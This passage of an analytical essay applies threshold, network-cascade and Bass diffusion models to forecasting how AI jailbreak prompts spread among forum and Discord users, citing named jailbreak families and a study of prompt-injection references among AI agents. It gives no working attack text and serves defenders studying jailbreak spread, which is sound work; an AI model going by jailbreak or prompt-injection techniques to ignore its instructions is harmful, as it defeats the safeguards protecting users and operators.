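So far the thresholds in each forum have been fixed and known. Granovetter also asked what happens when a crowd is a random sample of a city's population. Suppose 1% of the population has each threshold from 0% to 99%, as in his first example, and 100 people gather. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0%, so no riot starts. There is a further 14% chance that exactly one person has a threshold of 0% and nobody has a threshold of 1%, so that one person riots alone. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though the city's distribution of thresholds is the one that leads to a full riot.

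The same could be true of a jailbreak posted on two Discord servers with similar members. It might reach everyone on one server and nobody on the other, and neither the jailbreak itself nor the average member of each server would explain the difference. This would fit the 2023 data, which show many failures and a few successes, but so would the simpler explanation that most of the jailbreaks were bad.

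Macy and Evtushenko simulated Granovetter's second example on a computer, using 100 groups of 100 people with thresholds drawn at the critical standard deviation of 12.2. A quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. They then made individuals slightly unpredictable, so that each person usually followed their threshold but sometimes acted too early or failed to act. The error rate averaged 3% across the range of possible situations.

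This made the outcomes easier to predict, especially in large groups. Every group approached full adoption within about 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody joined on a whim and restarted a cascade that had stalled for want of one person. Groups of 1,000 reached everyone within about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before.

If forum members are similarly impulsive, as some surely are, Granovetter's first example exaggerates how much depends on one cautious person. A forum with thousands of members probably has somebody who will try a technique out of boredom. But impulsiveness can also make adoption harder to forecast. Macy and Evtushenko also studied groups with too few early adopters to start a cascade under fixed thresholds. When they added some randomness, a few accidental early adopters could occasionally set off the whole group. All of these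 results come from simulations, so they show how sensitive the model is to its assumptions but can't establish which assumptions fit jailbreak users.

### How neighbourhoods tip

Schelling's models cover people leaving as well as joining. In his tolerance model, everybody would like to live in one neighbourhood, as long as the ratio of the other race's residents to their own stays within a personal limit. People leave when the ratio exceeds their limit, starting with the least tolerant, and return when it no longer does.

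In his first example there are 100 white people, whose limits fall in a straight line. The most tolerant will accept two black residents for every white one, the median person will accept equal numbers, and the least tolerant will accept no black residents at all. If *w* white people live in the neighbourhood, and they are the most tolerant ones, the least tolerant among them has a limit of 2(1 − *w*/100). All of them will therefore stay as long as the number of black residents is no more than

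*w* × 2(1 − *w*/100)

So 50 white residents will accept up to 50 black residents, but 90 will accept only 18. There are also 50 black people, with the same range of limits.

A neighbourhood of 25 white and 25 black residents would satisfy everyone in it, but it would also attract more white people from outside who were content with that ratio. As they moved in, the least tolerant black residents would leave. Each departure would worsen the ratio for those who remained, so more would leave, until none were left. From a different starting point, the white residents would all leave instead. The only stable outcomes are an all-white and an all-black neighbourhood, even though many mixtures would satisfy everyone in them.

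With more tolerance, a stable mixture becomes possible. Schelling considered 100 people of each race, with tolerance limits ranging from a ratio of five to one down to zero. The neighbourhood could then settle at 80 white and 80 black residents. But if it began all white, it would stay that way unless more than a quarter of the black population moved in together. Smaller groups would be too heavily outnumbered and would leave.

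Making some people less tolerant can also produce a stable mixture. When Schelling changed the second example to have twice as many white people as black people, the mixture disappeared because too many white people wanted to move in. It returned if the less tolerant majority of white people became even less tolerant and stayed away. As in Granovetter's examples, the average was a poor predictor of the result.

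The model also did not support a universal tipping point. Schelling's *Models of Segregation* (1969), an earlier version of the work, found no important break that had to occur at 20% black residents, the level at which people at the time commonly thought a neighbourhood tipped. Economists including David Card later looked for tipping points in US census data. If neighbourhoods have no standard tipping point, there is little reason to expect one for jailbreaks, such as a number of posts or users after which any technique takes off.

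A jailbreak forum could lose its members by a similar process. Experienced users might leave a Discord server when newcomers outnumbered them too heavily, and each departure would raise the proportion of newcomers further. Nobody seems to have tested this, but threshold models can describe people leaving a community as well as joining it.

### What the checkerboard added

In the tolerance model, everyone reacts to the same ratio, whereas in Schelling's checkerboard model each person reacts to their own neighbours. Schelling placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 208 squares. Each counter represented a person who wanted at least half of their neighbours in the eight surrounding squares to be of their own kind. He moved the dissatisfied ones in turn to the nearest empty square that met this demand, until nobody wanted to move.

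At the start, about half of the average counter's neighbours were of its own kind. In one run, that share rose to roughly four-fifths, and the proportion of counters with no neighbours of the other kind rose from about 10% to 40%. When Schelling moved the counters in a different order, the average share of like neighbours reached 90%. Segregation was only slight when counters required about a third of their neighbours to be of their own kind.

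This was an agent-based simulation done by hand, and Schelling pointed out that readers could repeat it with pennies and nickels. It showed that local reactions could produce a strong pattern that nobody had intended. The order of moves greatly affected which squares ended up with which kind of counter, but had little effect on the general character of the result. A simulation of jailbreak users might likewise forecast that a few techniques will dominate a forum, but not which ones.

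People's preferences would also be hard to work out from the finished boards alone. In another version, people wanted three neighbours of their own kind and didn't care how many of the other kind they had. The board still separated into clusters, with just over 75% of neighbours alike.

*The Schelling Model* (2012), an online research notebook, calls Schelling's checkerboard model "extremely beautiful" but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in the United States. Schelling had deliberately left out organised discrimination and economic differences, and allowed that individual choice might matter less than either. A threshold model could likewise reproduce the growth of a famous jailbreak even if the real cause was a website's ranking or an influencer's video.

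### When popularity drives users away

Some people join a crowd and then leave when it gets too big. Granovetter mentioned a rioter who would join once half of the crowd had joined but go home once 90% had, for fear of reprisals. Jailbreak users may similarly worry about attracting the developer's attention, as the secrecy around the "Anarchy" prompts suggests.

Granovetter and Soong give each person two thresholds, a lower one for joining and a higher one for leaving. Let *F*<sub>lower</sub>(*r*) be the share of people whose lower threshold is at or below *r*, and *F*<sub>upper</sub>(*r*) the share whose upper threshold is. Anyone who has passed their upper threshold must also have passed their lower one, so the users in the next round are

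*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*<sub>lower</sub>(*r*(*t*)) − *F*<sub>upper</sub>(*r*(*t*))

Their example is narrow ties. Suppose 45% of men buy them. That is enough to meet the lower thresholds of 60% of men, but it exceeds the upper thresholds of 25%, so 60% − 25% = 35% will buy them in the next round.

An invented forum shows how this can put a ceiling on adoption. Suppose 10% of members try a new jailbreak immediately and the others have lower thresholds that run evenly from 0% to 90%. Without upper thresholds, everyone eventually adopts it. But suppose half of the members also have upper thresholds that run evenly from 0% to 100%. The rule becomes

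*r*(*t* + 1) = (0.1 + *r*) − *r*/2 = 0.1 + *r*/2

Adoption rises from 10% to 15% to 17.5%, then levels off at 20%. A forecaster who saw it stop there might think that only a fifth of the forum was interested in the technique.

Upper thresholds that lie close together can produce cycles. Suppose 10% of members again start immediately, but the others' lower thresholds run evenly from 0% to 45%, and everyone's upper threshold is between 40% and 60%. Use rises to 10%, then 30%, then 70%. That is above everyone's upper threshold, so they all stop. The first 10% then start again, and the cycle repeats.

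The slope of the curve again determines whether adoption settles. With one threshold per person, the curve can only rise, but with two it can also fall. Granovetter and Soong show that an equilibrium is stable only if the slope there is between −1 and 1. As a falling curve becomes steeper, adoption first alternates between two levels, then cycles through four, then eight. Eventually its fluctuations can be practically indistinguishable from random noise, even though each person follows a fixed rule.

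Alipour, Dokshin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Enough but not too many* that people in many settings appear to drop a behaviour when too many of their close contacts show it. Their results give some evidence of such an upper threshold in certain cases where people spread information.

For jailbreaks, a ceiling seems more plausible than a cycle. A member who expects a patch has good reason to discourage others from joining but little reason to stop using the technique, and might even use it more while it still works. The upper threshold probably applies better to sharing than to use, since members could stop posting publicly but keep using the prompt in private. Newcomers would then see fewer reports, which would slow adoption. A cycle would require people to stop using the technique before a patch and resume later, which they couldn't do once the developer had patched it.

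### What a forecaster would need to know

The threshold view implies that a forecaster should find out how many people are ready to adopt a technique at each level of use, not just the average threshold. Most of the important information is about people with low thresholds. In Granovetter's first example, raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 reduced the cascade by 99 adopters, while raising another's from 90 to 91 reduced it by only ten.

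Thresholds measured for one jailbreak may not apply to the next. Granovetter stressed that a person's threshold varies from one riot to another, because what they stand to gain or lose differs. A user might try a short prompt after seeing one report but wait for ten before trying something that could get an account suspended. A forecaster would also need to know whose behaviour each person sees, since few members of a large forum read every post.

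Even if every threshold were known, the basic model could not predict when a jailbreak would spread, because it proceeds in rounds that could each last an hour or a month. A forecaster would have to estimate the length of a round separately, and that length might change as news of the jailbreak spread. Belaustegui, Sinhmar and colleagues (2026), in *A Continuous-Time and State-Space Relaxation of the Linear Threshold Model*, argue that these fixed steps prevent the model from representing decisions that people make at different speeds. They also object that it ignores signals too weak to pass a threshold, such as the effect of two reports on someone who needs three. Their version lets time and people's states vary continuously.

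Forecasting a tipping point requires measuring thresholds very precisely. In the bell-curve example, 4.8% of members have a threshold of 5% or lower when the standard deviation is 12, compared with 6.2% when it is 13. Adoption stops at 4% of members in the first forum and reaches everyone in the second. A random survey of 1,000 members would estimate the share with these low thresholds with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between the two forums.

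## The threshold view on networks: adoption depends on whom each user sees

In Granovetter's basic model, every member of a forum knows how many others have adopted a technique. Real members miss most posts, so each reacts to a different small part of the crowd. In the forum of 100 members with thresholds from 0 to 99, everyone eventually adopts when everyone sees every adoption. But if the member with a threshold of 1 misses the first user's report, the cascade stops at one user, even though nobody's threshold has changed.

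### People whom one contact can persuade

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave each person a fixed set of contacts. People adopt once a certain share of their contacts have adopted, and then remain adopters. At a threshold of 25%, someone with four contacts needs one adopter among them, and someone with 20 contacts needs five. The model starts with a single adopter or a very small group.

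In a large network where each person has only a few contacts, two early adopters will rarely share a contact. At first, then, almost nobody sees more than one adopter, so the behaviour has to spread through people for whom one is enough. Watts calls these people vulnerable. A person with *k* contacts is vulnerable if their threshold is 1/*k* or lower. Two people with the same threshold can therefore differ in vulnerability if one follows three people and the other follows 30.

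A large cascade also requires vulnerable people to be in contact with one another, so that the behaviour can pass along a chain of them. Watts showed that this happens in a random network when

Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*ρ<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>* > *z*

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of people who have *k* contacts, *ρ<sub>k</sub>* is the share of those people who are vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of contacts. The Σ means the sum over all values of *k*.

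Dividing both sides by *z* makes the condition easier to understand. Popular people are at the end of more links, so a link from an adopter leads to someone with *k* contacts with probability *kp<sub>k</sub>*/*z*. That person is vulnerable with probability *ρ<sub>k</sub>*. If they adopt, they expose *k* − 1 new people, everyone they know except the adopter who persuaded them. The sum is the average number of new exposures that each exposure leads to. If it is above one, the chain can keep going, as in an epidemic.

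### Why eight contacts can be worse than four

Watts worked through a case in which everyone has a threshold of 0.18. Since 1/0.18 is about 5.6, people with five contacts or fewer are vulnerable and people with six or more are not. In a random network, the number of contacts follows a Poisson distribution, so *p<sub>k</sub>* = e<sup>−*z*</sup>*z<sup>k</sup>*/*k*!. Only values of *k* up to 5 count towards the sum, and the *k*(*k* − 1) cancels the two largest factors of *k*!. This leaves

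*z* × P(Poisson(*z*) ≤ 3) > 1

where P(Poisson(*z*) ≤ 3) is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean *z* is 3 or less.

| Average contacts (*z*) | P(Poisson(*z*) ≤ 3) | Product | Large cascade possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | No |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.71 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.73 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.91 | No |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.34 | No |

The condition holds from about 1.0 to 5.8 contacts. Below that range, the network consists of small separate pieces. Above it, most people have so many contacts that one adopter is too small a share of them to matter. Outside the range, a single user can't start a large cascade, though a big enough starting group still might.

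Large cascades became possible in more networks when Watts let thresholds vary, but in fewer when he made the number of contacts much more unequal. A person with a low threshold can still have many contacts to pass the behaviour on to, while a person who is vulnerable only because they have few contacts can't pass it on to many people.

### Rare, large and hard to foresee

Just inside the upper limit, vulnerable people are scarce but still form a connected cluster. Most new behaviours soon die out because they reach only people with too many contacts to be swayed by one adopter. Very occasionally, the first adopter has a contact in the vulnerable cluster, and the behaviour spreads through it. People who need to see two or three adopters then adopt too, and since nearly everyone in such a dense network has many contacts, almost the whole population ends up adopting.

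In one set of 1,000 simulated runs, each with 1,000 people who had 6.14 contacts on average, Watts found one cascade that reached about the whole population. Adoption stayed small in the other runs. (The average is slightly above the calculated limit because the formula assumes an infinitely large network.) A forecaster who had watched several hundred of the failed runs would reasonably have concluded that nothing could spread there, since nothing about how the successful run started would have distinguished it from the others beforehand.

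Watching prominent accounts would help only in some networks. Near the lower limit, the best-connected people are much more likely than average to set off a large cascade. Near the upper limit, their advantage is smaller, and people with an average number of contacts start most of the large cascades because such people are more common.

The sizes of past cascades could suggest which limit a real network is near. In Watts's model, cascades near the lower limit came in all sizes, with small ones the most common, while those near the upper limit were either tiny or almost total. He didn't have good enough data on real cascades to tell these patterns apart. Some jailbreak families of 2023 were medium-sized, which looks more like a network near the lower limit, though those sizes measure sharing, not use.

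### Do silent members count?

The upper limit exists because contacts who haven't adopted count against the behaviour. Watts thought this natural, since each signal matters less to a person who receives many. If his example applied to a Discord server where members see posts from hundreds of others, almost nobody there would be vulnerable.

This assumption seems doubtful for jailbreaks, because a member who hasn't tried a technique usually leaves no trace. Someone who reads three reports of success will probably react in much the same way whether the server has 50 members or 5,000. Their threshold is then a number of people instead of a share. If a share *v* of members will adopt after one report, however many contacts they have, Watts's condition for a random network simplifies to

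*v* × *z* > 1

With eight contacts on average, a large cascade is possible if more than 12.5% of members are that easily persuaded. With 100 contacts, the required share falls to 1%. The upper limit no longer applies, and more contacts always make a cascade easier.

Non-adopters do become visible when they comment that a prompt failed. If ten such comments cancel out one report of success, something like the upper limit could return. So a forecaster who doesn't know how members react to silence and to reports of failure can't tell whether a larger forum makes a cascade more or less likely.

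### Why news can travel further than behaviour

Granovetter argued in 1973 that news travels further through acquaintances than through close friends, because acquaintances link groups that otherwise have little contact. For example, a villager with a cousin in the city can bring home news of factory jobs. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, asked whether such long-distance ties also help spread behaviours that people adopt only after hearing from several sources.

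The number of sources is different from the number of exposures. Ten posts by one enthusiast are ten exposures but only one source. A person might want several sources because a behaviour becomes more useful, believable, acceptable or exciting as others take it up. For jailbreaks, believability seems to matter most.

Suppose people stand in a circle, each knows the two nearest people on either side, and each adopts a behaviour once two contacts have adopted it. If two neighbours start, the behaviour spreads all the way round, because the next person always knows the last two adopters. Now suppose a tie to someone across the circle replaces one of these local ties. That distant person has only one adopting contact and does not adopt, whereas if one contact were enough, the behaviour would spread from there as well. Removing the local tie can also stop the spread at that point, if the next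 person needed it to have two adopting contacts.

Getting across this circle takes three ties. Two go to the same distant person, who adopts. The third goes to that person's neighbour, who then also has two adopting contacts. Centola and Macy call the ties between two neighbourhoods a bridge, and the number of ties its width. If people need *a* sources, the bridge must have a width of at least

*a* + (*a* − 1) + … + 1 = *a*(*a* + 1)/2

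That is one tie for simple contagion, three when people need two sources, and six when they need three.

Centola and Macy then simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced some of the local ties with random ones. When people needed only one source to adopt the behaviour, even a few random ties made it spread faster. When they needed two, a moderate number of random ties helped, but the behaviour stopped spreading once more than about 10% of all ties were random. When they needed three, the limit was about 3%. In every run, the behaviour reached either at least 99% of people or fewer than 1%.

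The pattern held when thresholds varied and when a few people had extra influence. In a network with a few extremely popular members, the limit for people who needed two sources fell to about 0.1%. A popular member's support still counted as only one source, so the others needed a second person to confirm it.

These results come from simulations. In 2007, Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested whether behaviours need wide bridges. Centola published an online experiment on the question in 2010. The closest evidence they had in 2007 came from the blogging site LiveJournal, where people were more likely to join a community if their friends in it were also friends with one another.

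### From one server to another

A jailbreak might be popular on one Discord server and unknown on another. If someone who belongs to both posts it on the second, everyone who reads the post learns about the technique, but from only one source. Members who want two sources before trying it will wait. If two or three people from the first server vouch for it separately, some members will try it, and their reports will bring in others.

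If Centola and Macy are right, people on the second server could know about a jailbreak well before many of them used it. Whether its use spread there would depend on how many active members the two servers shared. A forecaster who watched for the first post on each new server might wrongly expect wide use to follow.

The 2023 data are consistent with narrow bridges, since few accounts shared jailbreaks in more than one source and movement between platforms was often slow. But secrecy could also explain some of the delay, as with the "Anarchy" prompts. And one person can carry a text to a new server without persuading anyone there to use it.

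Some bridges between servers may be wide. *Complex contagions* (2022), a chapter on this research, notes that wide bridges can form on social media between people who live far apart. For example, friends who joined a new server together could confirm one another's reports. Centola and Macy also allowed that random ties might help complex contagion in networks of many small, dense clusters with few ties between them. Discord servers are more like such networks than like a grid, so the limit of 10% may not apply to them.

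### A few impulsive users can change the result

A single post can reach thousands of people, and a few of them may try a jailbreak without waiting for others to try it first. If one in a thousand members of a 5,000-member server does so, the post produces five new users. If those five report success, members who wanted two, three or even five sources now have them, even though only one person brought the jailbreak to the server.

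Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, showed mathematically how much difference such people make. They also started with a circle in which each person has four contacts and normally needs to see two adopters, but they let people occasionally adopt after seeing only one. They then replaced half the ties with random ones. In simulations with 1,000 people, this made the behaviour spread faster as long as the chance of adopting after seeing only one adopter was above 0.74% per round. That minimum chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the network. Random ties also sped up the spread in simulations on hundreds of real social networks.

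Centola and Macy had also tested a model in which people's behaviour was partly random, and found that random ties still hindered the spread. But adopters in their model could give the behaviour up, and were more likely to do so when few of their contacts supported it. In the model of Eckles and colleagues, adopters never give it up, which seems closer to how people use jailbreaks.

Either random or clustered networks can be better at spreading a behaviour, depending on conditions. According to *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024), random ties help a behaviour reach more people, while clustered ties provide more reinforcement. Clustered networks did better than random ones by 5% or more only when reinforcement was at least twice the baseline chance of adoption. Empirical studies rarely find reinforcement that strong.

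For jailbreaks, the useful measurement would be how much more likely people are to try a technique after a second independent report than after the first. If the difference is small, a forecaster can mostly ignore the width of bridges between servers and treat jailbreaks as a simple contagion.

### Copying the crowd or copying what works

In all these models, people respond to how many others have adopted. They might instead respond to how well the adopters are doing. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, Almirall, Willmott and Cortés compare the two responses in an agent-based simulation of 1,000 firms over 100 periods. Each firm observes four others on average. Digital firms grow by an average of 150% per period and traditional ones by 15%, although the digital firms' results vary much more.

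Under the first rule, a firm goes digital when the share of all its neighbours that are digital reaches its threshold. Under the second, it considers only neighbours that are worth more than it is, and adopts when enough of those are digital. A run counts as a cascade only if at least half of the firms adopt, the share of adopters rises from 10% to 50% within 45 periods, and that share grows by two percentage points in at least one period.

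With 1% of firms digital at the start, copying successful neighbours produced a cascade in 99% of runs, and in the median run 90% of firms adopted. Copying the crowd never produced a cascade, and adoption stayed at about 1%. In a comparison case, each firm had a fixed chance of adopting in every period. About half eventually adopted, but too gradually to count as a cascade.

Part of the difference comes from the small number of neighbours. The average threshold was 70%, so a typical firm that copied the crowd needed at least three of its four neighbours to be digital. A firm that copied successful neighbours might have only one neighbour more successful than itself, and if that one was digital, the share was 100%. When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful digital neighbours, the cascades disappeared. Copying successful neighbours was therefore close to a simple contagion,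 where one adopting neighbour is enough, except that it spread through successful firms.

With more neighbours, the rule did depend on reinforcement. Firms that observed 50 others had typically seen about 25 successful digital firms by the time they adopted. Cascades disappeared again when firms observed 100 or more.

A few firms with low thresholds could also make a cascade much more likely. In a network near its tipping point, 20% of runs produced a cascade when every firm had the same threshold. This rose to 86% when 5% of firms had low thresholds and the rest had slightly higher ones to keep the average unchanged. But for the same total change in thresholds, lowering every firm's threshold sometimes worked better than lowering only a minority's.

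The position of the first adopters also mattered. Cascades occurred in 47% of runs when the first adopters were scattered at random, 86% when they were the best-connected firms and 16% when they were all in one cluster.

Almirall and colleagues chose settings near the tipping point to make differences visible, so these percentages aren't forecasts. Cascades almost disappeared when digital firms grew only twice as fast as traditional ones.

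Jailbreak users seem more likely to copy what works than to copy the crowd. They post screenshots of the answers they got, and someone who keeps getting refusals has a reason to copy a person who doesn't. The two rules also lead to different predictions. If users copy success, a prompt that doesn't work should die out no matter how many people post it, and a complete patch should end recruitment almost immediately because there are no new successes to see. If they copy the crowd, a useless prompt could spread for a while, and old posts could keep attracting people after a patch.

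The comparison with firms is imperfect, because a jailbreak is much cheaper to test than a digital business. Users may look to other people's success mostly to decide which of many prompts to test first.

### Can a network resist any small group of adopters?

A defender wants to know whether a jailbreak can be contained no matter who gets it first. Harris and Topaz (2026) give an exact condition for this in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*. Their paper is about misconduct in institutions such as banks and police departments, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that people adopt under social pressure and don't give up.

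In their model, some people influence a person more than others do. Let *w<sub>ij</sub>* be the pressure on person *i* when person *j* adopts, and let *θ<sub>i</sub>* be the total pressure from others that *i* needs before adopting. For each person, add up the *k* strongest pressures that others could exert, and call the total *T<sub>k</sub>*(*i*). No group of *k* or fewer initial adopters can persuade anyone else if, and only if,

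*T<sub>k</sub>*(*i*) < *θ<sub>i</sub>* for every person *i*

For example, a forum member might need a total pressure of 1.5 to adopt and have four contacts who would exert 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The two strongest add up to 1.4, so no two contacts can persuade this member, but the three strongest add up to 1.6, so those three can. If every member can resist their *k* strongest contacts, then *k* initial adopters persuade nobody in the first round. The second round starts from the same position, so nobody new ever adopts.

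This test is very strict because Harris and Topaz count even one extra adopter as a cascade. A forum fails it at *k* = 1 if one member will copy anybody, even if the spread would end with that member. Watts's condition concerns large cascades, so it would be more useful to a developer worried about a jailbreak reaching thousands of people.

The test also requires a defender to know every member's threshold and how much each member influences every other. A forum of 10,000 members has almost 100 million of these possible influences. Harris and Topaz call estimating these quantities "the binding constraint". A shortcut is to find the threshold *θ* of the most easily persuaded member and a limit *w* on the pressure any member exerts on another. Any group smaller than *θ*/*w* is then harmless. But a survey would probably miss the most easily persuaded member.

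For large populations, Harris and Topaz offer an approximation that needs only two quantities. Let *α* be the pressure each person would feel if everyone else had adopted, and let *f*(0<sup>+</sup>) be the density of people whose thresholds are just above zero. Small starts grow if

*α* × *f*(0<sup>+</sup>) > 1

This is the same slope rule that identifies a tipping point in Granovetter's model, applied at zero adoption. If pressure equals the share of members who have adopted, *α* is 1. In that case, if 2% of members have thresholds between 0% and 1%, the density is about 2 and a small initial group of adopters grows. If only 0.5% of members have thresholds in that range, the density is about 0.5 and the group doesn't grow.

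The approximation also suggests that separating enthusiasts from other users can make a cascade more likely. In an example from Harris and Topaz, this quantity is 1.3 for one group and 0.6 for another when each is considered alone, so a small start would grow only in the first. If both groups influence everyone equally, the combined value is 0.95 and the start doesn't grow. The start does grow if more than about 65% of the influence on people comes from their own group. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that died out on a general AI forum could spread after the enthusiasts moved to their own server, even if nobody's threshold changed.

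Harris and Topaz consider two ways to make a network safer. One is to weaken some people's influence on others, which requires knowing who influences whom. The other is to reduce the standing pressure on people to adopt, so that they need more social pressure before they do. For jailbreaks, part of that standing pressure may come from refusals of harmless requests, which give ordinary users a reason to look for a way around them. A developer could reduce these refusals for everyone without knowing anything about the network, but couldn't calculate how large a reduction would be enough.

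## The popularity view: one exposure is enough

A jailbreak is a piece of text that anyone can copy and test within a minute, so seeing it once on a popular page may be enough for someone to adopt it. On the popularity view, spread therefore depends on how many people see a technique and what share of them try it, and a forecaster can mostly ignore thresholds and wide bridges.

People seem to copy jailbreaks readily. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a user study in which 41 of the 43 participants in the expert groups imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree. However, they were attempting jailbreaks for researchers, and the figure doesn't show how many times they had seen the original prompts.

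A prompt's visibility may also matter more than how well it works. Among the seven well-known prompts that Zhao and colleagues counted in their chat logs, "JailMommy" had the highest success rate (71%), but "Do Anything Now" had the most users. This evidence is weak because the study used automatic filters to measure success, and success depended partly on what each user asked for.

Some larger decisions also seem to need only one exposure. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, followed 276,431 academics on X and concluded that those who joined its rival Bluesky did so mostly through simple contagion. They could open a Bluesky account without leaving X, so they had little need to wait for their contacts to move. Trying a jailbreak doesn't require giving anything up either, though the user risks a ban.

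### Two reasons to adopt

The best-known model of this kind comes from marketing. Frank Bass published it in 1969 to describe sales of new products, and Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many versions that followed. In the Bass model, people adopt either because they come across the product themselves, for example through advertising, or because they imitate people who already have it. If *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then

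d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

The last factor, 1 − *F*, is the share who haven't adopted yet. They adopt at a rate of *p* + *qF*, where *p* measures discovery and *q* measures imitation.

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) found average values of *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 across 213 applications. With these values, the remaining people adopt at a rate of 3% per time unit when nobody has adopted, 6.8% when a tenth have, and 10.6% when a fifth have. Each additional tenth raises the rate by 3.8 percentage points. The first adopter a person hears about is therefore as persuasive as the fifth, whereas in a threshold model the first four might have no effect and the fifth might lead the person to adopt.

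If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−(*p*+*q*)*t*</sup>) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)e<sup>−(*p*+*q*)*t*</sup>)

Multiplying out the first equation gives *p* + (*q* − *p*)*F* − *qF*², which is largest when *F* = (*q* − *p*)/2*q*. The solution reaches that share at

*t\** = ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*)

For the typical values this is ln(12.67)/0.41, or about 6.2 time units.

| Time | Adopted so far (%) | New adopters per time unit (%) |
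|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 23 | 9.1 |
| 6.2 | 46 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 65 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 81 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 97 | 1.1 |

The adoption rate almost quadruples between the launch and the peak. But the model has no tipping point, because d*F*/d*t* is positive at every level of adoption below 100%. If 8.5% of people had already adopted at the start, the forum would be two time units ahead on the same curve.

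The time unit is usually a year for a consumer product, but it might be a day or a week for a jailbreak. Nobody appears to have published estimates of *p* and *q* for jailbreaks, and the values could be very different from those for consumer products. If *p* is larger than *q*, as it might be for a prompt at the top of a page that every enthusiast checks, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so a forecaster would have no slow early phase in which to notice the jailbreak.

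### Fitting the curve too early

To predict the number of users, a forecaster also needs *m*, the number of people who will ever adopt. This number is hard to estimate from early data, because the curves for small and large markets can look much alike at first.

*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* measures the problem for 12 innovations. When later observations were added and cumulative adoption rose by 10%, the estimate of *m*, the size of the market, rose by about 5% on average, the estimate of *p* rose by 15%, and the estimate of *q* fell by 10%. If those rates held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimate of *m* would rise by about 40% and the estimate of *q* would fall by more than half. A developer who fitted the model in a jailbreak's first week would probably underestimate its final reach and overestimate how much of its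 growth came from users persuading one another.

Even if the model fit the data perfectly, we wouldn't know how each person found the jailbreak. In the model, discovery accounts for a share (*p*/*q*) ln(1 + *q*/*p*) of all adopters, or about 21% for the typical values. *The Bass diffusion model* (Di Lucchio and Modanese, 2024) counts the two kinds of adopter separately in a simulation, but doing the same with forum data would require a record of where each user first saw the prompt.

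The peak can also come earlier than the formula predicts when some people have far more contacts than others. Di Lucchio and Modanese used *p* = 0.025 and *q* = 0.155, for which the basic formula puts the peak at about 10.1 time units. On a random network of 1,000 people whose best-connected member had 46 contacts, the peak came at 7.7. It came at 6.2 when that member had 92 contacts, and raising the number to 140 made almost no difference. These results come from solving equations for the network. The matching agent-based runs peaked at 8, 7 and 10, so the best-connected member's number of contacts predicted the timing less reliably in those runs.

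### The reproduction number

Nobody in the basic Bass model ever stops using the product. Langrené and colleagues include a version in which adopters give it up at a rate *μ*. Without its random fluctuations, it becomes

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*) − *μF*

Suppose people learn about a jailbreak only from other users, so that *p* is zero. While *F* is small, use changes at a rate of roughly (*q* − *μ*)*F*, so it grows only if *q*/*μ* is above one. This ratio is the average number of people each early user passes the technique to before giving it up. Epidemiologists call it the basic reproduction number, or *R*<sub>0</sub>.

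With *q* = 0.38 and *μ* = 0.19, *R*<sub>0</sub> is 2, and use levels off at 1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>, or half the population. If a partial patch makes people give up four times as quickly, *R*<sub>0</sub> falls to 0.5 and use shrinks towards zero, whatever its starting level.

The *R*<sub>0</sub> threshold of 1 is the point at which users recruit others as fast as they quit. Unlike a personal threshold, it applies even if nobody pays attention to how many others have adopted the technique. Above it, starting with more users only makes the technique less likely to die out by chance. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is 1.5 and the number of people each user recruits follows a Poisson distribution, a technique that starts with one user dies out 42% of the time. With ten initial users, the chance falls to about one in 6,000.

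A technique can also become popular with an *R*<sub>0</sub> below 1. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5 and 10,000 people adopt a jailbreak after watching a video, they recruit about 5,000 others, who recruit 2,500, and so on. The total approaches 20,000, half of them from the video. Doubling the initial audience would double the total. A forecaster needs to know about the video, since recruitment between users would never have produced a large number on its own.

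An average over several forums can hide growth in one of them. *When is the R = 1 epidemic stability threshold meaningful?* shows that an overall reproduction number of 1 often combines groups where infections are rising with groups where they are falling. If 90 jailbreak users on Reddit recruit 0.9 people each before giving up, and ten on Discord recruit 1.9 each, the next generation again has 100 users and the technique looks stable. The three generations after that have about 109, 134 and 189 users, because the Discord group grows faster than the Reddit group shrinks.

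### An estimate that can't fall below one

The closest thing to a published *R*<sub>0</sub> for jailbreaks comes from Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents set up by people. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 370,737 posts from the network's first 12 days and searched them for references to 47 capabilities. They classed some capabilities as benign, some as dual-use and seven as risky, including prompt injection, a technique related to jailbreaking in which someone manipulates an agent into ignoring its instructions.

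They estimated the reproduction number for each class as

*R*<sub>0</sub> = 1/(1 − *f*)

where *f* is the share of agents that had referred to a capability in that class by the end of the 12 days. The results were 3.53 for dual-use capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones and 1.26 for risky ones.

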